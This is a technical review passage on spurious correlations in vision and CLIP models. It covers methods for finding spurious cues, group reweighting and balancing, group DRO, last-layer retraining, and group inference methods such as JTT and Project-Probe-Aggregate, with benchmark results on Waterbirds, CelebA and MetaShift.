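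In the melanoma classifier, two of the most influential components responded to red or pink hues and accounted for 4.9% and 2.8% of the contributions. Dreyer and colleagues retrained the classifier with random amounts of the red-hue direction added to the embeddings. After this, adding red lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6, which is good evidence that they had found a real cause. The method's weak point is that most components in their ImageNet dictionary had no clear interpretation.

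*Beyond Benchmarks* (September 2026) uses a much simpler operation. It subtracts the average embedding of a class from the embedding of each test image in that class, clusters what is left, and has a generative VLM describe a collage from each cluster in five words. The subtraction should make rare exceptions stand out. If the class average contains 0.9 of the typical background part, like the one calculated for UrbanCars, a typical image keeps 0.1 of that part after the subtraction and an exception keeps 1.9.

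### Candidates proposed by language models

Other recent methods start from a list of guesses. *SpurLens* (2025), which targets models that answer in free text, uses a language model to propose cues that might accompany an object and the detector OWLv2 to rank images by whether each cue is present. Human annotators checked the ten highest- and ten lowest-ranked images for 45 classes and mostly agreed with the detector. *LADDER* (2024) uses language models to form hypotheses about a classifier's errors on photographs, chest X-rays and mammograms. Different language models stressed different attributes, though their hypotheses overlapped substantially. *GH-ESD* (2025), which covers object detection and segmentation, adds a statistical check of each hypothesis against the model's errors. Guessing suits cues that a person would find unsurprising, such as babies with pacifiers, but seems less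 likely to turn up a cue like a clothing clip on an X-ray.

All of these methods except SpurLens' ranking step work from a model's errors, which requires knowing the correct answers. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, dispense with class labels too. They take a set of images of one concept, such as people, and rank them by similarity to a query. A captioning model describes every image, and a language model extracts objects and descriptions from the captions. For each of these, say "smiling", they compare how often it occurs among the top-ranked images and in the whole set:

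$$\Delta(e)=p_{\text{top}}(e)-p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

The model AIMv2 over-represented smiling people by 12.3 points when given the query "person" on FairFace, a set of face photographs. Of 15 such associations that could also be tested on a second set of faces, 14 went in the same direction.

Parent and colleagues prove that a biased captioner can't reverse the sign of $\Delta$ as long as it detects each attribute better than chance. Their proof assumes that the captioner's error rates for an attribute are the same in the top-ranked images as in the rest. Suppose instead that 30% of the images in both sets show a smile, and the captioner mentions 90% of the smiles among the top images but 60% overall. The observed shares would be 27% and 18%, an apparent bias of 9 points when the true difference is zero. Captioners and CLIP learn from similar web data, so such correlated errors are quite possible.

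The same work also provides an outside test of RaVL, comparing it with SPELUNKA on a different task. Parent and colleagues used 16 features from each method to predict which images CLIP ranks in the top 5% for a query. They scored the predictions by AUROC, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. An adapted RaVL that clusters image quadrants scored between 0.61 and 0.75 on four datasets, while SPELUNKA scored between 0.92 and 0.97. A version of RaVL that used class labels scored 0.74 and 0.79 on the two datasets that had them.

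These numbers are weak evidence about RaVL's ability to find spurious features. Any feature close to the query scores well on the test, including core ones. For example, the word "television" would predict the top images for "TV" very well. The adaptation also replaced object regions with quadrants and dropped the fine-tuned classifier that Varma and colleagues designed the method for. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have independently repeated RaVL's own experiment, with or without the true regions.

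## Reweighting and balancing when groups are known

When the spurious attribute is labelled in every training image, each image's group is known, and training can be adjusted to change how much each group counts. In ordinary training on Waterbirds, the 56 images of waterbirds on land get 1.2% of the weight in the average loss. The simplest remedies raise that share by weighting those images more heavily, showing them more often or discarding images from the other groups.

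### Three kinds of balance

Balancing gives a chosen set of categories equal total weight in training. If there are $K$ categories and category $c$ has $n_c$ of the $N$ images, each of its images gets the weight

$$w_c=\frac{N}{K\,n_c}$$

The categories can be the classes, the values of the spurious attribute or the groups. On Waterbirds, these choices give very different weights.

| Group | Images | Balancing classes | Balancing backgrounds | Balancing groups |
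|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 2.15 | 0.67 | 21.4 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0.65 | 1.93 | 6.5 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 2.15 | 1.93 | 1.13 |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.34 |

Balancing the classes leaves the correlation within each class intact and reduces the weight of landbirds on water, which are a minority group. Balancing the backgrounds gives every image on land the same lower weight. This reduces the weight of waterbirds on land and leaves the odds that a bird on land is a landbird at 62 to 1. Only balancing the groups brings those odds to 1 to 1.

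The correlation can be removed without making the groups equal. Weights of 14.7, 5.2, 0.27 and 0.78, in the order of the table, would make class and background independent while keeping the original proportions of landbirds and of land backgrounds. Making the groups equal also removes the model's bias toward the more common class, which helps when the goal is worst-group accuracy (WGA).

### Weighting, upsampling and subsampling

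Importance weighting multiplies each image's loss by the weight of its group:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_w(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_{g_n}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_n),y_n\big)$$

Upsampling changes which images enter each batch without altering the loss. It picks a group uniformly at random, then an image from that group. Upsampling and weighting have the same expected gradient, but individual batches differ. With weighting, more than two thirds of batches of 32 Waterbirds images contain no waterbird on land, and when one does appear, it counts 62 times as much as a landbird on land. With upsampling, a batch contains eight waterbirds on land on average, and each of the 56 images in that group appears about 21 times in 4,795 draws.

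Subsampling discards images until every group is the same size as the smallest group. That leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds (4.7%) and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA (3.4%).

Subsampling often works better than weighting for networks that fit their training data perfectly, even though in theory it wastes data. The smallest group limits the precision of both methods. But if losses vary equally within each group, the weighted average over all 4,795 images estimates the group-balanced loss as precisely as an evenly split sample of about 650 images would, and subsampling leaves only 224.

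### Why weights stop working

If a model's loss is zero on every training image, the weighted loss is also zero, whatever the weights. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, but the weights lose their effect in much the same way. Let $m$ be the margin of an image, meaning how far the score of the correct class exceeds that of the other. For a large margin, the weighted loss is approximately

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

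A weight 62 times larger therefore has the same effect as requiring a margin larger by ln 62, or 4.1. That increase is large if typical margins are around 2, but small once training has pushed them to 40. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that a linear model trained by logistic regression without regularisation converges, on separable data, to the classifier with the largest margin. The images nearest the boundary determine that classifier, and positive weights don't change it.

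Subsampling does change it by removing some of those images. It also changes how much a model would have to memorise. On the full training set, a model that relies on the background has to memorise the 240 exceptions, while one that relies on the bird with 90% accuracy has to memorise about 480 images. Weighting changes neither number. In the subsample of 224, the background gives the wrong label for 112 images and the bird for about 22, so relying on the bird becomes easier.

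Idrissi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on artificial data with one spurious feature, one core feature and 1,200 noise features. Without rebalancing, the classifier used the spurious feature for most examples and the noise to memorise the rest. After subsampling, it used the core feature. Upsampling the small groups also worked, but only if training stopped early.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a related result for maximum-margin classifiers on heavy-tailed data, where extreme values are fairly common. A large group usually contains more extreme examples than a small one, and these push the boundary towards the small group. Cutting all groups to the same size removes this asymmetry and lowers the worst-group error.

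Reweighting therefore needs regularisation that keeps the model from fitting every training image. Early stopping does this, and it also makes upsampling resemble subsampling. One pass of 4,795 group-balanced draws from Waterbirds includes only about 29% of the landbirds on land. Idrissi and colleagues' best upsampled model stopped after three passes, when it would have seen about 64% of them.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

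Equal weights don't guarantee equal accuracy, because some groups are harder to learn than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues studied when they introduced Waterbirds, adjusts the weights during training. It minimises the worst-group loss:

$$\min_\theta\max_g \hat{\mathcal{L}}_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\max_{q}\sum_g q_g\,\hat{\mathcal{L}}_g(\theta),\qquad q_g\ge 0,\;\sum_g q_g=1$$

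The two sides are equal because the weighted sum is largest when $q$ puts all its weight on the worst group. Switching all the weight from one group to another at each step would make training unstable, so the algorithm changes $q$ gradually. After each batch it makes two updates:

$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta \hat{\mathcal{L}}_g}}{\sum_{g'}q_{g'}\,e^{\eta \hat{\mathcal{L}}_{g'}}},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\sum_g q_g\nabla\hat{\mathcal{L}}_g(\theta)$$

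Suppose all four groups start with a weight of 0.25 and $\eta$ is 0.1. If one group has a loss of 2.0 and the other three each have a loss of 0.1, ten updates raise its weight to 0.69. As its loss approaches that of the others, its weight stops growing. The extra computation adds less than 5% to the training time.

For convex losses, some fixed weighting of the groups gives the same solution as group DRO. But nobody knows this weighting in advance, and for neural networks it may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points where group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6 and no fixed weighting does better than 1.0.

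Group DRO has the same weakness as fixed weights if the model fits every training example. When Sagawa and colleagues used it to train a ResNet-50 to convergence on CelebA with standard settings, training WGA was 100% but test WGA was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. Raising the penalty on large model weights from 0.0001 to 0.1 increased group DRO's test WGA to 86.7%. On Waterbirds, a penalty of 1.0 increased it from 76.9% to 84.6%.

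Even then, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group before taking the maximum. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training still gives more weight to the small group after its training loss has fallen to the level of the others. WGA rose to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

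### How much simple balancing achieves

Sagawa and colleagues compared methods using the same range of penalties and early stopping for each. On Waterbirds, WGA was 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for upsampling and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA, the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Upsampling achieved most of group DRO's gain over ordinary training on both datasets.

Idrissi and colleagues questioned the rest of it. They tested each method with 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. The models were again ResNet-50s pre-trained on ImageNet. The two right-hand columns show averages over Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets.

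| Method | Waterbirds WGA | CelebA WGA | Change in WGA with weak regularisation | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | −9.4 | 39 |
| Class upsampling | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 | −6.5 | 39 |
| Class subsampling | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 79.9 ± 3.3 | −8.5 | 19 |
| Group upsampling | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | −12.0 | 33 |
| Group subsampling | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | −1.5 | 5 |
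| Group DRO | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | −10.3 | 39 |

On these two image datasets, the three methods that use group labels perform too similarly to rank. Group subsampling is by far the fastest. It is also the only one whose performance hardly depends on regularisation, as expected from the margin argument.

The most surprising result in the table is the ordinary baseline, which reaches 85.5% on Waterbirds, 21.8 points above the one in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison. Group subsampling improves on the 85.5% baseline by only 3.6 points. Both teams chose their settings using group-labelled validation images, so the difference between their baselines most likely comes from Idrissi and colleagues' wider search. Much of the published gain from group methods may therefore come from comparison with a poorly tuned baseline. Idrissi and colleagues also found that choosing settings by average validation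 accuracy instead lowered WGA by 15.6 points for ordinary training and 10.4 points for group subsampling.

Group DRO clearly outperforms balancing on MultiNLI, scoring 78.0% against 69.6% for the best balancing method. MultiNLI is a text dataset in which the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words such as "never" are the spurious attribute. Only 7% of the training examples contain such a word, and Idrissi and colleagues suggest that forcing the groups to be equal does more harm than this mild correlation. Their conjecture is consistent with the weighting, because equal groups would give that 7% half of the total influence.

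### Class balancing in long fine-tuning

Class balancing is an attractive default because it needs no attribute labels. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) show how it can fail. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2, a convolutional network pre-trained on ImageNet, without early stopping, and used about three times the usual number of training steps on CelebA.

With class upsampling or class weighting, WGA on CelebA collapsed during training and ended no higher than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe the model overfits the blond men. Blond people are the smaller class, so class upsampling shows each of their pictures 5.7 times as often as a picture of someone with other hair. Over a long run, the network therefore has many chances to memorise the same 1,387 men. Early stopping largely prevented the collapse.

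Class subsampling avoided it on CelebA, where balancing the classes keeps every blond man and removes only people who aren't blond. The same method lowered WGA on Waterbirds, where cutting the larger class, landbirds, to 1,113 images leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. Idrissi and colleagues advise against class subsampling altogether, but it seems to fail mainly when the larger class contains a small minority group.

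LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise called mixture balancing, which discards part of the larger class, for example down to a ratio of 2 to 1, and then upsamples the smaller class to make up the difference. On Waterbirds, this would keep about 111 landbirds on water and show each waterbird twice as often as each landbird. Mixture balancing reached a WGA of 81.1% on this dataset, compared with 79.9% for class upsampling. On CelebA, class subsampling remained best, at 74.1%. Choosing the method by its lowest accuracy on any class, which requires no group labels, led to the same choices as choosing by WGA.

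Balancing may not make the groups equally easy to learn. LaBonte and colleagues measured how widely each group's features spread along their main direction, and found that within a class the minority group almost always had the larger spread. They suggest that this contributes to its lower accuracy. But some of the difference could be a statistical artefact, because with many more feature dimensions than images, the largest spread in a sample overestimates the true one, and the bias is greater for small groups.

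### Retraining the last layer

Group subsampling trains the whole network on a few hundred images, although only the final decision may need correcting. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether a network that relies on the background still learns to recognise the birds. They trained a ResNet-50 normally on Waterbirds and measured a WGA of 73.8%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, WGA rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. Even a network whose training data contained no exceptions to the bird-background correlation reached 94% on the grey images, although its WGA on the ordinary test images was 38.4%.

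Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), therefore keeps the trained encoder $\phi$ and replaces the classifier on top of it. It takes a set of images with group labels, keeps all images of the smallest group and draws equally many at random from each of the others. On this balanced set $B_k$ it fits a logistic regression, and it repeats the process with ten random draws and averages the results:

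$$\hat w=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\arg\min_{w}\left[\frac{1}{|B_k|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B_k}\ell\big(w^\top\phi(x),y\big)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1\right]$$

The penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute weights, sets many weights to zero, which helps when there are more features than images. Only $\lambda$ needs tuning. Averaging the weights of linear classifiers is the same as averaging their scores, so averaging over the ten draws uses more images from the large groups while keeping the groups balanced.

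Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced sets from the validation images. On Waterbirds, WGA rose from 74.9% to 92.9% while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, WGA rose from 46.9% to 88.3% while average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. Reusing the training images worked less well, plausibly because the encoder had already fitted them, including the exceptions, so their features looked easier to separate than those of new images. A frozen CLIP encoder that was never trained on the task should not have this problem.

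DFR can only use features that the last layer still represents. In one of Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, each picture had a handwritten digit in its top half and a car or truck below it. When the digit predicted the vehicle perfectly in training, retraining the last layer could not fully recover the vehicle features. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard key attributes towards the last layer. They select features from all layers, retrain the classifier on them, and report significantly higher WGA on several benchmarks.

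### Results on CLIP

All the networks so far were pre-trained on ImageNet labels or text alone. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on frozen CLIP encoders. The table gives WGA, with average accuracy in brackets where the paper reports it. The linear probe row matches Zhang and Ré's baselines, and the other rows use group labels.

| Method | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA |
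|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 7.9% (93.5%) | 11.9% (94.7%) | 65.9% (97.6%) | 28.3% (94.7%) |
| Group DRO | 75.1% (83.8%) | 84.1% (89.5%) | 90.8% (96.4%) | 88.3% (91.2%) |
| DFR | 73.2% (83.8%) | 80.0% (92.8%) | 89.7% (97.8%) | 85.6% (90.8%) |
| Group prior correction | 86.8% | 91.5% | – | – |

Group labels help a lot here, but the loss in average accuracy depends on the encoder. On Waterbirds, DFR lowered the ResNet's average accuracy by almost 10 points but did not lower the ViT's. This fits the earlier calculation that a model gains little from the background when it represents the bird clearly.

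Group prior correction is part of Zhu and colleagues' own method, which normally works with inferred groups. Instead of predicting the class, a linear classifier predicts the group. Let $h_g(x)$ be its score for group $g$ and $\beta_g$ the group's share of the training images. The loss is

$$-\ln\frac{e^{h_g(x)+\tau\ln\beta_g}}{\sum_{g'}e^{h_{g'}(x)+\tau\ln\beta_{g'}}}$$

With $\tau=1$, the $\beta$ terms make the training logit for a waterbird on land 4.1 lower than the logit for a landbird on land, because waterbirds on land are 62 times rarer. The classifier has to make up the difference from the image. The $\beta$ terms are dropped at test time, so the classifier treats all groups as equally common. Summing the weight vectors of the groups in each class then gives an ordinary class predictor.

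When groups are equally common, the rule with the lowest possible error adds the values $e^{h_g(x)}$ of a class's groups. This predictor instead adds the scores $h_g(x)$, which amounts to multiplying those values, so Zhu and colleagues' statement that it achieves the lowest possible error isn't quite right. Adding the scores does keep the classifier linear, and it evidently works well.

The 11.7-point lead over group DRO on the ResNet's Waterbirds embeddings is suspicious. Both results come from the same frozen encoder, so the embeddings allow a WGA of at least 86.8%. Group DRO may have needed different settings, as the ordinary probe on the same embeddings probably did. The comparison also omits plain group upsampling and subsampling, which performed well in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments.

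Other ways of training CLIP narrow the gap further. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-L/14 with a plain contrastive loss and matched DFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, using group labels only to choose when to stop training.

*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) applied group DRO to learned prompts in the image encoder of a ViT-B/16. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.4% with true background labels and 75.3% with random ones. Ordinary training reached 75.0%, so the gain came from the labels and not from the extra prompts.

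Sampling groups in equal shares may not be best. Zhao and colleagues varied an exponent $\alpha$ on the sampling weights, using groups that their algorithm had inferred. An $\alpha$ of 1 gives the original weighting, and larger values favour small groups more. WGA peaked at an $\alpha$ of about 1.8 on Waterbirds and 1.2 on CelebA, then fell at higher values. They attribute the fall to overfitting the small groups.

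### Balancing image-text data

Balancing is harder for CLIP's own training data, because captions mention thousands of things and no single label divides them into classes. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin et al., 2024) balances such data by statistics instead of groups. Its algorithm reduces both representation bias, where one sex appears more often than the other, and association bias, where sex correlates with something else in the data, such as an occupation. This scales far better than equalizing groups, because 100 yes-or-no concepts and one binary attribute give only 100 correlations to remove but 2<sup>101</sup> groups to equalize.

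They found that fine-tuning on balanced data works well against representation bias but less well against association bias, the kind that resembles a spurious correlation. Balancing tended to improve zero-shot classification but could worsen image-text retrieval.

Balancing the groups to remove one correlation can also create another. Suppose the Waterbirds pictures were real photographs, and a fence was visible behind 23% of landbirds on either background, 20% of waterbirds on water and 80% of waterbirds on land, many of which live in parks. Before balancing, 95% of waterbirds are on water, so 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 23% of waterbirds have a fence, the same as landbirds. After balancing, 50% of waterbirds have one but still only 23% of landbirds, so the fence becomes a spurious feature. This would not happen if fences depended only on the background, because balancing would then remove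 any link between fences and the class.

*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff et al., 2024) covers this problem in general. They show that a balanced dataset often differs from one in which only the unwanted dependence is missing, and that balancing can interfere with other remedies such as regularisation. Before balancing the data, they recommend drawing a causal graph of the task, a diagram of which variables influence which.

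### Filling rare groups with generated images

Upsampling repeats the few images in the minority groups, and subsampling discards most of the others. Zhao and colleagues mention work that avoids both by generating new images for the minority groups. A generated image of a duck in a wood adds variety that another copy of an existing photograph would not, as long as the image really shows a duck.

Generated images are risky because they often carry traces of how they were made, which a network can learn as easily as it learns compression settings. Making each minority group in Waterbirds as large as the majority group of its class would take 1,001 generated images of waterbirds on land and 3,314 of landbirds on water, bringing the training set to 9,110 images. The background alone would then no longer predict the label.

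But a network that can tell generated images from real ones could still follow the background in real images and do the opposite in generated ones. That rule would classify 97.4% of the training set correctly but misclassify every real waterbird on land. Generating equal numbers of images for all four groups would remove the benefit of treating generated images differently, although the real images would still contain the original correlation. Testing on real minority images is therefore essential, because a generated test set could hide the failure completely.

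## Inferring groups when labels are missing

Balancing the groups requires a background label for every training image, but most people who fine-tune a model only have class labels. Several methods therefore guess the groups from a model's mistakes. They train a first model that relies on the spurious feature, assume that the images it misclassifies belong to minority groups, and use these guesses in place of human group labels to train a second model.

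The guess is only as good as the first model is biased. Suppose the background fits the class in a share $\rho$ of the images, and the first model's answer follows the background except in a small share $\epsilon$ of cases. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, show that the share of minority images among its errors is then

$$P(\text{minority}\mid\text{error})=\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

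For Waterbirds, where $\rho$ is 0.95, the share is 72% if $\epsilon$ is 0.02, 50% if it is 0.05, and 32% if it is 0.10. Typical images outnumber exceptions by 19 to 1, so even a low error rate on typical images produces many false alarms.

### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) is the simplest version of this idea, and most later methods build on it. JTT first trains a model normally for a limited number of epochs and puts the training images it misclassifies into an error set $E$. Training stops early because a network that has fitted every image would leave $E$ empty. JTT then trains a second model with importance weighting, giving every image in $E$ the same weight $\lambda > 1$ and every other image a weight of 1.

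The error set stays fixed during the second stage. When Liu and colleagues recomputed it during training, worst-group accuracy (WGA) on Waterbirds was 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs and 88.6% with updates every 50. Presumably the minority images leave the set as soon as the model learns them, lose their extra weight, and the model then misclassifies them again.

JTT raised WGA from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by 4.0 and 7.6 points. Across these and two text datasets, it closed 75% of the WGA gap between ordinary training and group DRO. These results depend on tuning with group-labelled validation data. When Liu and colleagues tuned for average accuracy instead, WGA on Waterbirds was only 62.5%.

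The gains are also smaller against a stronger baseline. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned ordinary training well, it came within two points of JTT on both image datasets. Their class upsampling, which doesn't use the model's errors, did about as well as JTT.

The makeup of the error set may explain why class balancing does so well. On Waterbirds, the set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of it, so it must have held about 257 images. Based on the published breakdown, more than half of these (about 136) were waterbirds on water, which is a majority group. About 69 were landbirds on water and 4 were landbirds on land.

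Liu and colleagues suspect that the first model misclassifies waterbirds on water because waterbirds are the rarer class. These images looked like false alarms, but they were useful, since removing them all from the error set lowered WGA by 6 points. Replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group lowered WGA by only 0.7 points. JTT therefore seems to work by changing the proportions of groups and classes, not by finding especially informative images.

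### Project-Probe-Aggregate

JTT depends on the first model happening to rely on the background. Zhu and colleagues, whose group prior correction appeared in the previous section, use CLIP's text encoder to strengthen that reliance. Their method, Project-Probe-Aggregate (PPA), works on frozen image embeddings and has three steps.

The first step removes what the class names describe. Let $Z$ be a matrix whose rows are the text embeddings of the K class names, such as "a photo of a waterbird". The projection

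$$\Pi=I-Z^\top(ZZ^\top)^{-1}Z$$

deletes the part of an image embedding $x$ that lies along those text embeddings. The similarity of $\Pi x$ to every class name is zero, so a zero-shot classifier could no longer tell the classes apart. For two classes and a CLIP ResNet-50, this deletes 2 of 1,024 dimensions. PPA then trains a linear classifier on $\Pi x$.

During this training, PPA adds the logarithm of each class's share of the data to that class's score. This makes the classifier less likely to predict landbirds merely because they are common. That bias is probably why so many waterbirds on water ended up in JTT's error set.

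Zhu and colleagues use linear regression to explain why the projection increases reliance on the background. If $\gamma$ is the weight of the spurious feature before the projection, its weight afterwards is

$$\gamma'=\gamma+\frac{r_s^\top r_o}{r_s^\top r_s}$$

Here $r_s$ is the spurious feature and $r_o$ is what the deleted core features contributed to the prediction, both after subtracting whatever the remaining features can predict. For example, suppose the label is +1 or −1 and always equals a core feature, while the background matches the label in 95% of images. A regression of the label on both features gives the background a weight of 0. If the projection deletes the core feature and nothing else can replace it, the background's weight rises to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

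The weight rises only if the deleted part is positively correlated with the spurious feature, and the argument also depends on the class names corresponding to core features. That second condition is only partly true for CLIP. Its zero-shot classifier is less accurate on images with misleading backgrounds, so the difference between its class embeddings must contain some background information, which the projection also deletes. Zhu and colleagues warn that the method may also fail where the text encoder has little information about the classes, as with diseases on X-rays.

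In the second step, PPA records whether the biased classifier predicts each training image's class correctly. Each combination of class and correctness is a pseudo-group, so Waterbirds has four. PPA then trains a new linear classifier on the full embedding $x$ to predict the pseudo-group, using the group prior correction to compensate for the groups' different sizes. The third step sums the weight vectors of the pseudo-groups within each class, as before, so predicting a class at test time doesn't require inferring a group. For two classes and a ResNet-50, the group classifier has 4,096 weights.

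Zhu and colleagues tested the parts separately on the ResNet-50.

| Training | Waterbirds WGA | CelebA WGA | MetaShift WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 7.9% | 11.9% | 75.4% |
| Projection without prior correction | 54.4% | 29.4% | 86.2% |
| Prior correction without projection | 81.6% | 70.0% | 89.2% |
| Both (PPA) | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| Prior correction with true groups | 86.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

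MetaShift is a set of photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, more often outdoors. On Waterbirds and MetaShift, the prior correction produces most of the gain, even with pseudo-groups from an ordinary biased model. The projection helps far more on CelebA, where it adds 21.1 points. True group labels would add at most 2.5 points to PPA on any of the three datasets.

### What the optimality claim assumes

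Zhu and colleagues also claim that their classifier is the best possible one for balanced group error, which is the mean error rate over the groups:

$$\mathrm{BGE}(f)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal G}P\big(f(x)\neq y\mid g\big)$$

The rule that minimises it picks the class with the largest sum of $P(g\mid x)/P(g)$ over its groups. This rule requires the true groups and exact group probabilities, whereas PPA has pseudo-groups and a linear classifier's estimates. PPA also sums the logarithms of these ratios instead of the ratios themselves, as noted in the previous section.

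Adding the ratios and adding their logarithms can give different answers. Suppose the ratios for an image, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.50 and 0.02 for the two waterbird groups and 0.24 for each landbird group. "Waterbird" has the higher sum, 0.52 to 0.48. But adding logarithms is equivalent to comparing products, and "landbird" has the higher product, 0.058 to 0.010.

The two rules agree if the bird and the background provide independent evidence. Each ratio is then a bird factor times a background factor, and both rules choose the class with the larger bird factor. This independence may roughly hold for Waterbirds, whose images are birds pasted onto backgrounds. Even the correct rule minimises a mean, so it doesn't guarantee the highest possible worst-group accuracy.

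### Finding the 56 waterbirds on land

Zhu and colleagues used a CLIP ResNet-50 to compare how well three methods find the rarest group in the Waterbirds training set. Recall is the percentage of the group's 56 images that a method flags, and precision is the percentage of flagged images that belong to the group. The two right-hand columns are calculated from these percentages. Zhang and Ré's method, contrastive adapters, flags the images that the zero-shot model misclassifies.

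| Method | Recall | Precision | Found, out of 56 | Flagged in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive adapters | 46.4% | 15.6% | 26 | about 167 |
| JTT | 78.6% | 24.1% | 44 | about 183 |
| PPA | 80.4% | 44.3% | 45 | about 102 |

PPA finds only one more waterbird on land than JTT. Its precision is higher because it flags fewer other images, about 57 compared with about 139 for JTT.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the other flagged images show. The 184 landbirds on water are exceptions too, so a perfect method would also flag them and have a precision of 56/240, or 23.3%, which is lower than PPA's. If the published precision covers every flagged image, PPA flagged at most 57 of those landbirds and missed at least 127.

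The precision may instead cover only the flagged waterbirds. Zhu and colleagues report an average zero-shot accuracy of 92.4%. In a training set of this size, that would mean about 360 errors, far more than the 167 implied for the zero-shot rule. If the precision does cover only waterbirds, the other flagged images are waterbirds on water, and flagging fewer of them means the pseudo-groups match the backgrounds better.

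The inferred groups don't have to be completely accurate in either case. When Zhu and colleagues assigned random pseudo-groups to some of the training images without changing their classes, worst-group accuracy remained high as long as fewer than 10% of the images were affected.

### Recalibrating the embeddings

*Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses the errors to change the image embeddings instead of the classifier's weights. The method freezes both of CLIP's encoders and trains only the projection layer on the image side. It first trains this layer with ordinary cross-entropy, then uses the training images that the resulting model misclassifies as the calibration set.

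They then start again from the pre-trained layer. For each image in the calibration set, called the anchor, they draw a set $P$ of 16 images of the same class that the first model classified correctly, and a set $N$ of 16 images from other classes. If $u$ is the anchor's embedding, the calibration loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cal}}=-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{v\in P\cup\{c_y\}}\log\frac{e^{u\cdot v/\tau}}{e^{u\cdot v/\tau}+\sum_{n\in N}e^{u\cdot n/\tau}}$$

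where $c_y$ is an estimate of the centre of the anchor's class. After each draw, the method moves this centre towards the average of the new positive images:

$$c_y\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,c_y+\gamma\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{v\in P}v$$

If the first model misclassified a duck in a forest, the loss pulls its embedding towards those of correctly classified waterbirds, most of them on water, and pushes it away from those of landbirds. A second loss covers the whole training set. It raises the cosine similarity between images of the same class and lowers it between images of different classes.

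Removing the second loss lowered the ResNet-50's WGA on Waterbirds from 76.9% to 69.7%. Leaving out the class centre lowered WGA to 73.1%, but choosing the nearest images of other classes instead of random ones made almost no difference.

Ordinary training of the same layer gave a WGA of 45.6% on Waterbirds. But recalibration lowered average accuracy from 94.1% to 77.6%, so the small remaining gap of 0.7 points between average accuracy and WGA partly reflects worse results on typical images. The ViT-L/14 lost much less average accuracy, which fell from 97.6% to 96.8%, while its WGA rose from 57.9% to 88.2%.

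You et al. also tested recalibration on CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset where the task is to identify images with no medical finding and the groups combine this label with race and sex. It raised the ResNet's WGA from 18.5% to 54.4%, still below the 68.3% that group DRO reached with true group labels. Average accuracy dropped from 90.0% to 62.8%, which would be hard to accept in a clinic.

### Results across benchmarks

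The next table gives the WGA that Zhu and colleagues list for these methods. For all the trained models, the checkpoint was selected using group-labelled validation images.

| Method | ResNet-50: Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | ViT-L/14: Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 54.2% | 55.0% | 86.2% | 26.5% | 27.0% | 93.2% |
| Linear probe | 7.9% | 11.9% | 75.4% | 65.9% | 28.3% | 84.6% |
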